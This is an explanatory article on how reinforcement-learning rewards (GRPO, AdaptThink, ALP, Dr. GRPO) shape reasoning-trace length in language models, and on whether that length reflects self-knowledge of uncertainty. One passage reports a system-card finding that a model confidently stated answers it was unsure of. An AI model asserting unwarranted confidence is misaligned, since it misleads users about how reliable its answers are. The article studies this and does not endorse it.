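# Adaptive reasoning length in language models trained with reinforcement learning, and whether it reflects self-knowledge of uncertainty

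## Reasoning tags, rewards and what knowing one's own uncertainty would mean

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The first widely known ones, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, reasoned at length about almost everything, including sums that an ordinary chatbot gets right straight away. This uses computing time and keeps users waiting. Since 2025, several groups have therefore made reasoning length adaptive using reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts. The trained model skips the written steps on some problems, writes brief ones on others, and may write thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) on hard ones.

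Researchers disagree about whether adaptive reasoning length shows that a language model knows when it is uncertain. The behavior resembles self-knowledge in people. A student who answers one exam question immediately and works through the next on scrap paper usually has some sense of which answer might be wrong. Researchers disagree about whether this is also true of language models partly because the evidence is mixed and partly because it is unclear what "knowing" would mean for a language model.

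### A response with reasoning and a response without

Two tags separate the reasoning from the answer. The opening tag is the word "think" in angle brackets, and the closing tag has a slash before the word. The text between them is the reasoning trace, and the number of tokens in it is the trace length. For example, a model asked how long a train journey takes if it starts at 9:40 and ends at 13:15 might respond in either of these ways.

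| Part of the response | With a reasoning trace | With an empty tag pair |
|---|---|---|
| Opening tag | Present | Present |
| Between the tags | From 9:40 to 13:40 is four hours. 13:15 is 25 minutes earlier, so 3 hours 35 minutes. Check: 9:40 plus 3:35 gives 13:15. | Nothing |
| Closing tag | Present | Present |
| Answer | The journey takes 3 hours 35 minutes. | The journey takes 3 hours 35 minutes. |

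Real traces are messier. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) includes one in which the model squares both sides of an equation, rearranges the result into a quartic, writes "Wait, wait" and starts again from the beginning.

An empty pair of reasoning tags is easy to produce on demand. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, put the opening tag at the end of the prompt and forced the closing tag as the first token of the response. The model then went directly to its solution, which still contained working. On MATH500, a set of 500 high-school competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 658 tokens per response with an empty trace and 4,887 with a full one. So "no-thinking mode", the usual name for answering after an empty or very short trace, means less written reasoning, and a token count that stops at the closing tag misses any reasoning written after it.

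### Training on answers that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, a simple program can do the scoring by comparing the final answer with the known one or running the code against test cases. An outcome reward depends only on that check. DeepSeek-AI based its training on such rewards and a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The "policy" is the model, viewed as a rule that assigns probabilities to its next outputs.

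GRPO starts by having the policy write a group of responses to one question. DeepSeek-AI used 16 per question for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version it trained by reinforcement learning alone. Each response gets a reward, and the algorithm converts each reward into an advantage, which is its distance from the group average in standard deviations:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

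The update then raises the probability of tokens in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in responses with a negative advantage, with limits on how far a single update can move the policy.

Suppose three of the four responses in a group have traces of about 300 tokens and end in a wrong answer, while the fourth runs to 900 tokens and ends in the right one. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The right response gets an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong response gets −0.58. The update reinforces the whole of the long response, including the parts that made it long, such as the opening of the trace, the "wait" halfway through and the second attempt. This happens even though the reward doesn't depend on length. If all four responses had been right, every advantage would have been zero and the policy would have learned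 nothing from the question.

The reward in *DeepSeek-R1* had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning inside the tags. It had no term for length, but responses grew steadily longer during training, and the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek-AI credits the growth solely to the model's own adaptation, which is a little too strong. Length and performance both jumped at step 8,200, when the developers doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and some versions of GRPO have a length bias in their formula.

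An outcome reward also has no term for confidence, so a wrong answer scores zero whether it follows two pages of hesitation or none. The reward favors brevity only if developers add a penalty on tokens or a fixed bonus for skipping the trace. The policy then earns more by distinguishing problems where a trace changes the outcome from those where it doesn't. A signal of its own likely failure would help it do this, but there are other ways.

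Commercial developers now sell adaptive length as a standard feature and disclose little about how they produce it. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a 2026 guide for programmers, Claude decides on each request whether to think and how much, within one of five effort levels. At the default level it almost always thinks, and at the lowest it skips the reasoning trace on simple tasks. OpenAI offers settings from "none" to "max", depending on the model, and says its models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks at any setting. Google's *Gemini thinking* says that reasoning effort follows the complexity of the request by default. This documentation covers settings, costs and token limits, but not the reward behind the behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the training after pretraining only as "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" towards the values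 in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. OpenAI also withholds the text of the raw reasoning, but reports how many tokens it used.

Outside researchers therefore work mostly with small open models. Zhu and Li's (2025) survey of the methods, *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, found that the most common choices were Alibaba's QwQ and models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Results from these models may not carry over to the commercial systems of late 2026.

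### Four things that trace length could follow

Zhu and Li describe adaptive thinking as a response to the difficulty of the input, as does Google's documentation. Anthropic instead says that Claude reasons where it judges that reasoning will help. Difficulty and the expected benefit of reasoning are separate quantities, and at least two others could determine the length of a reasoning trace.

Difficulty is how hard a problem is by a measure that does not depend on the model under test, such as the number of steps in the shortest solution. Uncertainty is how likely the model is to be wrong on the problem, as far as its own state indicates. The value of thinking is how much a trace raises the pass rate, weighed against the compute the trace uses. The pass rate is the share of a model's sampled answers to one problem that are correct. Resemblance is how similar the problem is to those in the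 training data. These four quantities tend to vary together in ordinary schoolwork, so a graph of trace length against difficulty does little to show which of them trace length follows. The problems below separate them. The entries are expectations for a typical model, not measurements.

| Problem | Difficulty | Uncertainty before reasoning | Value of thinking | Resemblance to training problems |
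|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two six-digit numbers | Many easy steps | High | High | High |
| A famous olympiad problem with published solutions | High | Low | Low | Very high |
| The birthday of a minor local official | A single fact | High | Near zero | High in form |
| A one-step deduction in invented symbols | Low | Moderate | Small | Low |

The birthday question shows why reasoning length can be an unreliable measure of uncertainty. Reasoning can't recover a date that the model never learned, so even a model that perfectly recognized its own ignorance would have no reason to write a long trace. If a policy reasons only as much as is useful, its traces on such questions will be as short as those of a policy that is confident in its answer.

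Zhang and colleagues measured the benefit of thinking directly. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answer each MATH500 problem 16 times with a full trace and 16 times with an empty one. On levels 1 to 3 of the set's five difficulty levels, the empty trace gave comparable accuracy, and on level 1 it did slightly better. On levels 1 to 4, reasoning raised the pass rate for fewer than half of the problems. But the smaller 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell from 79.0% to 69.8% without the trace. The value of thinking therefore depends on the model as well as the problem, so a difficulty label alone can't determine it.

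If the reward penalizes tokens heavily enough, the sensible policy could be to reason about easy problems and answer hard ones without reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the smaller model's full responses were about 700 tokens longer than its no-thinking ones and scored 9.2 points higher. On the harder AIME 2024, they were nearly 9,900 tokens longer and scored 15.4 points higher. Reasoning therefore gained about eight times as many points per token on GSM8K.

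*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a finding by Palod and colleagues that trace length often reflects how close a problem is to the training data rather than how much computation it requires. If this holds widely, a long trace may mean that the problem is unfamiliar, or that it belongs to a familiar type that usually came with long solutions. Errors are often more common on unfamiliar problems, so length could predict mistakes even if the model has no internal estimate of error.

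### Choosing a mode and deciding when to stop

Trace length depends on two kinds of decision, which draw on different information. One is mode choice, the decision between thinking and no-thinking, which usually happens in the first token of the response. In Zhang and colleagues' set-up, this choice comes down to the probability of the closing tag right after the opening one, which anyone with access to the model can read. The policy has written no reasoning at that point, so whatever information it uses must come from its processing of the question.

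Hu and colleagues cite evidence that reasoning models distinguish simple from complex problems in their early layers, which gives them a signal that could guide how much they reason. But a tendency towards reasoning or answering directly can also be just a habit. Zhu and Li note that models trained by reinforcement learning frequently reason even when told to answer directly, while models trained only on worked examples follow the instruction.

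At every token of the reasoning, the policy gives some probability to the closing tag, and that probability can depend on the text it has already written. For example, two methods may have given the same result, or an attempt may have ended in a contradiction. A model that stops once its check succeeds is responding to evidence in the trace, and another reader of the trace could reach the same judgement. This is a useful skill, but it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than a correct mode choice would be. Trace length also depends on the amount of work, since a forty-step calculation needs a longer trace than a four-step one even if the model has no uncertainty about any step.

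### Ranking answers and estimating probabilities

Measuring how well trace length tracks error requires separating discrimination from calibration. Discrimination is the chance that a signal ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Papers usually report it as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Suppose a model answers six questions. Its three correct answers follow traces of 200, 400 and 900 tokens, and its three wrong answers follow traces of 700, 1,500 and 3,000. Pairing each correct answer with each wrong one makes nine pairs. The correct answer has the shorter trace in eight of them (the exception is 900 against 700), so the discrimination of trace length is 8/9, or about 0.89.

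Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right. Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly. If it gives 90% confidence for each correct answer and 80% for each wrong one, its discrimination is a perfect 1.0, but its calibration is poor because its average confidence is 85%. If it gives 50% every time, its average confidence matches its success rate, but its discrimination is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

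A token count can rank answers, but it is not a probability, so it cannot be overconfident or underconfident. To get a probability, a researcher measures accuracy at different trace lengths on a separate set of problems. If 19 of 20 answers with traces under 500 tokens were right, the researcher assigns a 95% chance of being right to new answers with traces that short. The calibration then comes as much from the researcher's measurements as from the model, and the measured relationship between length and accuracy may not hold for another subject or effort setting.

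High discrimination can mislead as well. Suppose a model writes 300-token traces for 100 easy problems and gets 95 right, then writes 8,000-token traces for 100 hard problems and gets 30 right. Within each set, length can't predict which answers are wrong because it is constant. Yet across all 200 problems, length predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.85, counting ties as half. Labeling each problem "easy" or "hard" would give the same score. Only a comparison that holds difficulty fixed can show that length carries information about this model's chances on a particular problem.

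### Monitoring and control

Psychologists have studied a version of this problem in people. In their 1990 work on metamemory, which is what people know about their own memory, Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens distinguished monitoring from control. Monitoring is having a signal of one's own likely success, such as the feeling that a name is on the tip of the tongue. Control is acting on that signal, for example by searching memory for longer, or by putting away a vocabulary list once the words seem learned. Either can fail while the other works, as when students accurately sense which words they have not learned but may still spend equal time on every word.

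For a language model, monitoring would be an internal state that tracks how likely the model is to be wrong, and control would mean that this state influences which reasoning mode the model uses or when it stops. A rule such as "geometry gets a long trace" produces sensible lengths without monitoring. Hu and colleagues describe studies in which linear probes, simple classifiers fitted to a model's internal activations, predict whether its answer is correct. The activations therefore contain information about correctness that the model's later computation may not use, although the same studies tie this information closely to the model's reflective behaviour.

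Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets a stricter standard, under which a model's description of its internal state counts as introspective only if it meets four criteria. The description must be accurate. It must be grounded, so that it would change if the state changed. The state must influence the description internally, not through text the model has already written. Finally, the description must rest on an internal representation of the state, rather than translating the state directly into words. Lindsey tested models by injecting the activation pattern of a concept and asking whether they noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection about 20% of the time under the best conditions, and the experiments gave only indirect evidence on the fourth criterion.

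Lindsey wrote the criteria for verbal reports, so they need some adaptation to apply to trace length, which doesn't describe anything. Accuracy becomes discrimination at fixed difficulty. Grounding becomes the causal question of whether the trace gets longer when an experimenter lowers the model's internal confidence without changing the problem. Mode choice fits the internality criterion better than stopping does, because at the first token the model has no earlier text of its own to read. Evidence about length alone may not be able to establish the fourth criterion, because a direct link from a state of likely failure to a longer trace would be control in Nelson and Narens's sense even if the model didn't represent that state as uncertainty.

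### Three views and the tests that separate them

Some hold that trace length expresses uncertainty. Their best argument is based on the reward. When the reward penalizes tokens, a policy does better by reserving reasoning for problems it would otherwise fail. An internal signal of likely failure would help it do this, so training should connect that signal to trace length. The argument does not require the model to have a concept of doubt.

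A more deflationary view is that reasoning length is a by-product of two processes. Long solutions take many tokens, and training leads the model to write long traces on the kinds of problem where long traces were rewarded. Both processes can produce a good match between length and error, though neither involves an estimate of error. The finding by Palod and colleagues fits this view.

Another possibility is that models have the uncertainty signal but don't use it to decide how long to reason. The probe results fit this. A passage in the Claude Opus 5 system card also fits loosely. Anthropic reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of, though this concerns what the model asserted, not how long it reasoned. Hu and colleagues also cite work by Shojaee and colleagues in which reasoning effort rose with complexity, then fell on the hardest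 problems even though plenty of token budget remained. This could be a failure to act on uncertainty, but a policy that had learned when thinking won't help would also reason less on those problems.

Several kinds of evidence are relevant to the dispute but do not settle it. Deriving the best policy from a reward formula shows what training favours, and training experiments show whether models learn it, but a policy can behave well for any of the reasons above. Comparisons with human thinking time can show that people and models slow down on the same problems, but all three views allow for this. The views predict different results in the following tests.

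| Test | If length expresses uncertainty | If length is a by-product | If the signal exists but does not set length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare right and wrong answers at equal difficulty and familiarity | Wrong answers follow longer traces | Little or no difference | Little difference in length, but a probe separates them |
| Vary the number of steps and the familiarity of a problem separately | Length follows the model's error rate | Length follows steps or familiarity even where the error rate does not | Length departs from the error rate and the probe follows it |
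| Ask the model for its confidence | Confidence and length agree | They agree only as far as both follow difficulty | Confidence predicts errors better than length does |
| Raise or lower the internal confidence signal | The trace shortens or lengthens | No change | Stated confidence may move and length does not |

An early mistake in a reasoning trace can make the trace longer by creating more work, so comparing right and wrong answers is a more reliable test for mode choice than for total length. Whether the model uses knowledge of its own uncertainty may also differ between choosing a mode and deciding when to stop. It could choose a mode from surface features of the question and still stop because it has actually checked its answer.

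## What the reward formulas ask a model to do

Two published rewards for adaptive reasoning favor different behavior on the same problems, and neither requires the model to estimate its probability of being wrong. Both points follow from the formulas alone.

### A bonus for skipping the trace

Zhang and colleagues designed AdaptThink to skip the reasoning trace as often as possible without losing accuracy. Let $s(y)$ be 1 if response $y$ starts with the closing tag and 0 otherwise, and let $R(x,y)$ be 1 if the response answers problem $x$ correctly and 0 otherwise. The goal is then

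$$\max\ \mathbb{E}[s(y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y')]$$

where $y'$ is a response from the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before training. The constraint covers average accuracy over the whole training set, so a gain on one problem can make up for a loss on another.

Reinforcement learning needs a single score for each response, so Zhang and colleagues moved the constraint into the objective with a weight $\lambda$:

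$$\max\ \mathbb{E}\big[s(y) + \lambda\,(R(x,y) - R(x,y'))\big]$$

Dividing by $\lambda$ and writing $\delta$ for $1/\lambda$ gives the advantage that AdaptThink uses in training:

$$A(x,y) = \delta\, s(y) + R(x,y) - \bar{R}_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

The last term is the reference model's pass rate on the problem, which the developers estimate by sampling several responses before training begins. The reward is therefore $\delta$ if the response skips the trace, plus 1 if its answer is correct, minus that pass rate.

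The original goal's constraint does not allow overall accuracy to fall, however many traces the model skips. The rewritten goal is looser because, with a fixed $\delta$ of 0.05, skipping 20 traces makes up for one lost correct answer.

Averaging the advantage over the responses in each mode shows when training favors skipping. Skipping has an average advantage of $\delta + \bar{R}_{\text{nothink}} - \bar{R}_{\text{ref}}$, and thinking has $\bar{R}_{\text{think}} - \bar{R}_{\text{ref}}$. The probability of skipping rises only if its average advantage is positive and larger than that of thinking, which requires

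$$\bar{R}_{\text{nothink}} + \delta > \bar{R}_{\text{ref}} \quad \text{and} \quad \bar{R}_{\text{nothink}} + \delta > \bar{R}_{\text{think}}$$

The reference pass rate is the same for both modes, so it cancels out of any comparison between them. It still affects training because the algorithm clips its updates, and clipping treats positive and negative advantages differently.

The original model started a reasoning trace on almost every problem, so ordinary sampling would have produced almost no skipped traces to reward. Zhang and colleagues therefore forced the first token to be the closing tag in half of the training samples and a typical opening word such as "Alright" in the other half, then corrected for the forced choice in the update. *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation*, a 2026 paper with a similar aim, instead fine-tunes the model on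 paired examples with and without a reasoning trace before reinforcement learning starts. Its reward also differs, combining correctness with a term that favors shorter outputs.

### Four problems under the bonus

Suppose $\delta$ is 0.05 and the thinking pass rate equals the reference pass rate, as it roughly would early in training. The pass rates below are invented.

| Problem | Pass rate without thinking | Pass rate with thinking | Average advantage of skipping | Favored mode |
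|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy equation | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.03 | No thinking |
| Long calculation | 0.40 | 0.80 | −0.35 | Thinking |
| Olympiad problem | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 | No thinking |
| Half-remembered fact | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | No thinking |

Thinking has an average advantage of zero in every row, so the reward favors it only for the long calculation, where skipping has a negative advantage. Skipping has the same advantage for the easy equation, which the model will almost certainly get right, as for the olympiad problem, which it will almost certainly get wrong. The push toward skipping is strongest for the half-remembered fact, which the model has an even chance of getting right, because reasoning doesn't help.

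The individual updates differ more between the two problems than the averages do. On the easy equation, an answer without a trace has an advantage of 0.08 if it is correct and −0.92 if it is wrong. On the olympiad problem, the advantages are 1.01 and 0.01. The wrong answer's advantage is positive there because the bonus is larger than the reference pass rate, so training slightly reinforces wrong answers given without a trace.

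The example also shows how the fixed bonus loosens the constraint. The policy that earns the most reward has an average accuracy of 56.75%, one point lower than the 57.75% from thinking about all four problems. The original goal would not have allowed that loss.

Zhang and colleagues describe their objective as adapting to difficulty, and say that it favors skipping thinking when a problem is simple enough. That description fits problems like the easy equation and the long calculation. However, the inequality measures how much thinking helps, which is also small on problems the model can't solve with or without thinking. A policy that maximized this reward would give short responses to both the easiest and the hardest problems, so a short response would be little evidence of whether the answer was right.

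### A length penalty that depends on the solve rate

The Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP), which Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, introduced, treats the olympiad problem differently. ALP has no separate no-thinking mode. It samples $K$ responses to each prompt $q$ and counts how many are right, which gives the solve rate $p_{\text{solved}}(q)$. Each response then receives

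$$r(y,q) = \mathbf{1}[\text{answer}(y) = y^*] - \beta\, N \max\big(p_{\text{solved}}(q),\ 1/K\big)$$

where $y^*$ is the correct answer and $\beta$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The more often the model solves a prompt, the more each token costs. The $1/K$ floor keeps a small charge on prompts that it never solves.

Xiang and colleagues define $N$ twice, once as the length of the trace and once as a normalization constant such as the maximum length. The formula works only with the first definition. A constant would lower the reward of every response to a prompt by the same amount, and GRPO would cancel that amount when subtracting the group average.

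To compare ALP with the skipping bonus, suppose thinking takes 5,000 extra tokens on each of the four problems, $\beta$ is 0.00001, and $K$ is 16. Those extra tokens then lower the reward by 0.05 on a prompt the model always solves.

| Problem | Solve rate with thinking | Gain from thinking | Charge for 5,000 tokens | Favored length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy equation | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.049 | Short |
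| Long calculation | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.040 | Long |
| Olympiad problem | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.003 (at the floor) | Long |
| Half-remembered fact | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.025 | Short |

The two rewards favor different choices only on the olympiad problem. Thinking raises the solve rate by two percentage points there, as it does on the easy equation, but ALP's penalty per token is about a sixteenth as large. Above the floor, ALP favors a longer trace when the gain is large relative to the solve rate, while AdaptThink's reward depends on the absolute gain. An increase from 2% to 4% is small in absolute terms but doubles the solve rate.

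So the formula barely penalizes long traces on problems the model almost always fails. If more reasoning has any chance of helping, the penalty hardly matters. If it has none, the formula still favors a short trace, but so weakly that the trace may stay about as long as it was before training. A model that followed the formula would write long traces on problems it usually fails, which is also what we would expect if length expressed uncertainty.

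Xiang and colleagues use "difficulty" to mean one minus the solve rate. This is the failure rate of the model being trained, so it is closer to uncertainty as defined above. The training algorithm can compute this rate because it has the answer key. The trained model has no solve rate for a new problem, and has to rely on whatever features of the problem were associated with high or low rates during training.

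The way GRPO processes the reward complicates this prediction. Xiang and colleagues' main model used a $\beta$ of 0.0000001, a hundredth of the value in the table. If $N$ counts tokens, even a trace that filled the 16,384-token training window would lose at most 0.0016 in reward. By the formula alone, 5,000 extra tokens would then raise the reward on the easy equation too, since they would add 0.02 and subtract about 0.0005. Yet training with this penalty roughly halved the model's token use.

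A likely explanation is that GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. Suppose four responses to one prompt have 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens and are all correct, so their rewards differ only in the length penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels $\beta$ and the solve rate, which gives advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. If all four responses are wrong, the advantages are the same, so the penalty is as strong as when all four are correct.

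This would happen often, since with 16 responses and a pass rate of 4%, about 52% of groups contain no right answer. In groups with both right and wrong answers, the correctness reward far outweighs such a small penalty. If Xiang and colleagues kept the standard division, most of the pressure to shorten came from groups whose responses were all right or all wrong. The training algorithm would then undo much of the leniency toward hard problems that the formula seems to provide.

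### How GRPO makes wrong responses longer

GRPO can also affect length when the reward contains no length term. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced this to the way the algorithm averages over tokens. Leaving out clipping, GRPO updates the policy in the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\sum_{t} \frac{\hat{A}_i}{|o_i|}\, \nabla \log \pi(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})$$

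where $i$ runs over the $G$ responses in the group and $t$ over the tokens of response $i$, $|o_i|$ is the number of those tokens, and $\hat{A}_i$ is the response's advantage. Each token therefore gets a weight of $\hat{A}_i / |o_i|$.

In a group with one right answer out of four, each wrong response has an advantage of −0.58. Dividing by length gives each token a weight of −0.0019 in a 300-token response, but only −0.00019 in a 3,000-token response. Training therefore favors longer responses when the answer is wrong. It also favors shorter responses when the answer is right, because each token then gets a larger boost.

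The division by length has no basis in the objective that GRPO is meant to maximize. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. The gradient of the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{|o|} \nabla \log \pi(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\,\big(R(q,o) - B(q)\big)\Big]$$

The baseline $B(q)$ can be the average reward. Subtracting it reduces noise without changing the expected gradient, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens always add up to 1. Neither the response length nor the standard deviation appears in this expression.

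Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), removes both divisions. The advantage becomes the reward minus the group average, and the algorithm divides the token sum by a constant, such as the maximum response length. In the group above, every token in a wrong response now has an advantage of −0.25, regardless of the response's length. They found that this made wrong responses substantially shorter.

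Removing the division by the standard deviation also stops the algorithm from giving extra weight to questions the model nearly always answers correctly or nearly always answers incorrectly. The division multiplies the centered rewards by about 4.1 when one of 16 responses is correct, compared with 2 when eight are correct.

The length bias also appears in implementations of PPO, an older algorithm from which GRPO derives. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations, and all of them divided by response length even though PPO's formula doesn't. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division does no harm.

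How much the bias matters is less clear. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the contributions of right and wrong responses roughly balance in GRPO, so the bias has little effect. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses instead of single tokens.

Some algebra supports the argument about balance. On a question with pass rate $p$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a right response has an advantage of $(1-p)/\sigma$ and a wrong one has $-p/\sigma$. If correctness is unrelated to length, responses of length $\ell$ have an average token weight of

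$$\frac{p(1-p) - (1-p)p}{\sigma \ell} = 0$$

This is true at every length, so the bias doesn't push the policy toward longer responses just because it usually fails a question. But it does if the policy can detect partway through that an attempt is going badly. If the chance of success has dropped to $q$, below the usual $p$, the average weight is $(q-p)/(\sigma\ell)$. This is negative and moves toward zero as the response gets longer, so continuing to write reduces the penalty.

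The length bias therefore doesn't fit neatly with either side. It can produce longer traces on wrong answers even when the extra reasoning is useless, as the by-product view predicts. But it can lengthen wrong responses selectively only if something distinguishes failing attempts from successful ones. That could be an internal estimate of failure or just visible signs in the text, such as an unusually messy equation. The bias also affects when the policy stops more than which mode it chooses, because it chooses the mode at the first token, with only the question as input.

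The experiments are consistent with an effect that is real but variable. *RL in Name Only* (2025) tests a simpler fine-tuning method and finds that a model trained on both right and wrong responses wrote more than one trained only on right responses. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise describes GRPO as favoring shorter responses when training uses only right answers and longer ones when it uses only wrong answers.

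The starting model also affects training. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), GRPO left wrong responses much longer than right ones on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and training was unstable. The same paper reports stable training on a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whose responses to the same prompt varied less in length.

*R²PO* (2026) reports that the average wrong answer grew from 281 to 295 tokens between an early checkpoint and a later stage of GRPO training, while the average right answer stayed at 212. These figures come from only 100 grade-school problems. Wrong answers were already about 70 tokens longer at the early checkpoint, so most of the gap existed before the growth that the paper attributes to the bias.

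### When an outcome reward alone leads to thinking

The length bias can lengthen a reasoning trace, but it doesn't explain why a policy would start one. Hanna and Corrado (2025) studied that question in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, using what they call a thought Markov decision process (thought MDP). An ordinary Markov decision process describes an agent that moves between states by taking actions, some of which bring rewards. A thought MDP adds thought states and thought actions. A thought action brings no reward and leaves the outside world unchanged, but it changes the agent's thought state, which can change what the agent does next.

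The first result is that the best possible policy never thinks. Suppose a policy takes $k$ thought actions and then acts. Each step multiplies later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, so thinking first multiplies the value of the eventual action by $\gamma^k$. The agent would do better to take that action immediately.

Thinking can still increase reward while the policy is imperfect. Hanna and Corrado proved that a step of policy improvement switches from acting to thinking only if the existing policy would get more reward from the new thought state than from the current one, by enough to outweigh the discount. The policy stops thinking when another step would add too little value to make up for the delay.

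One example is a corridor of ten positions with a goal at one end. The agent initially walks away from the goal in one thought state and straight toward it in the other. After one round of improvement, it learns to change its thought state and then walk. After four rounds, it walks directly when near the goal. After ten, it has learned the right action for every position and no longer thinks.

Language models don't seem to reach that last stage on long calculations. The proof assumes that a policy can assign any action to any state, including the right answer to every question. A real network does a limited amount of computation per token and probably can't produce the product of two large numbers immediately. Also, unlike the proof, Liu and colleagues' version of the objective has no discounting, so it doesn't penalize useless thoughts.

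Hanna and Corrado also tested whether language models meet the condition for thinking to emerge. They asked 11 models to add five four-digit numbers, either directly or after a worked series of partial sums. Every model was more accurate with the partial sums. Accuracy rose from 5% to 96% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, and from 0% to 49% for Llama-2-7b. However, the prompt supplied the partial sums, so the models had only one addition left to do. The test shows that useful intermediate text makes a right answer more likely, but not that the models would write that text themselves.

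Another of Hanna and Corrado's experiments shows that thinking can emerge without any estimate of uncertainty. They pretrained a small network to walk to one corner of a grid after outputting "A" and to the opposite corner after outputting "B", then rewarded it for visiting both corners in order. The trained agent output "A", walked to the first corner, output "B" and walked to the second. Its "thoughts" triggered skills it already had. A language model's "let me check" might work similarly, by making the text that usually follows those words more likely.

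### The value of computation

The idea that an agent should think only while thinking is worth the time and computation is much older than language models. Hay, Russell and colleagues report in *Selecting Computations* (2014) that James Matheson and I. J. Good arrived at it independently in 1968, and that Good suggested using it to control the search in chess programs. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the theory in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). Their earlier paper, *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), describes an Othello program that used this idea and soundly beat a standard search program while examining significantly fewer positions.

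*Learning to select computations* (2017) gives Russell and Wefald's definition of the value of a computation, which is the expected improvement in the agent's decision from doing it and continuing optimally, minus a penalty for all the computation involved. The agent should stop and act when no computation has positive value. AdaptThink's inequality is a one-step version that treats the entire trace as one computation, with the rise in pass rate as the benefit and $\delta$ as the penalty.

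Deciding when to stop is a harder problem, because the agent must choose again after every step. In Hay and colleagues' model, an agent chooses between options of unknown value and pays $c$ for each computation that gives it evidence. It tries to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \mu_i(S_N) - cN\big]$$

where $N$ is the number of computations and $\mu_i(S_N)$ is the expected value of option $i$ given the evidence at the end. An agent that considers only the next computation tends to stop too early, since changing its mind may take several. GRPO partly avoids this problem by scoring whole responses, so a step that only helps ten steps later can still get credit.

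In one of Hay and colleagues' examples, which bears on trace length, an agent chooses between two options. One succeeds exactly half the time. The other succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time, and the agent initially considers these equally likely. The agent can run simulated trials of the uncertain option. Each success doubles the odds that this option is the better one, and each failure halves them. With a suitable penalty per trial, the best policy is to continue until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two.

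The odds are then always four to one, so the agent picks the better option 80% of the time whether it ran two trials or 20. The number of trials therefore predicts its errors no better than guessing, with a discrimination of 0.5. But the agent tracks exactly how uncertain it is after every trial and uses this to decide when to stop. A model could likewise have self-knowledge even if the length of its reasoning doesn't predict its errors. Reasoning for longer when it is unsure could remove the difference in accuracy between its short and long traces.

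### What a policy needs to predict

The quantity that a policy must track to do well differs from one reward to another.

| Reward and algorithm | What the policy must distinguish | When |
|---|---|---|
| AdaptThink | Problems where thinking raises the pass rate by more than $\delta$ from those where it doesn't | At the first token |
| ALP, from the formula alone | Extra reasoning that gains more than its token charge, which rises with the solve rate, from reasoning that gains less | Throughout the trace |
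| Outcome reward with GRPO | Continuations likely to end in a right answer from the rest and, through the length bias, failing attempts from successful ones | Throughout the trace |
| Outcome reward with Dr. GRPO | Continuations likely to end in a right answer from the rest | Throughout the trace |

None of these requires a calibrated probability. AdaptThink requires only a yes-or-no decision, so a policy can earn the maximum reward with badly wrong estimates. For example, it might estimate a 6-point gain from thinking as 40 points and a 1-point gain as 4, and with $\delta$ at 5 points it would still choose correctly in both cases. The best policy would also either always or never skip thinking on a given problem, so its probability of skipping would not be a graded measure of confidence.

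A reward can be designed to require calibration. Suppose a model states a probability $c$ that its answer is right and earns $1-(c-R)^2$, where $R$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it is right 70% of the time, it earns 0.79 on average by stating 70% and 0.75 by stating 90%. Stating any probability other than the true rate lowers its average reward. The rewards for adaptive length have no term that penalizes miscalibration in this way.

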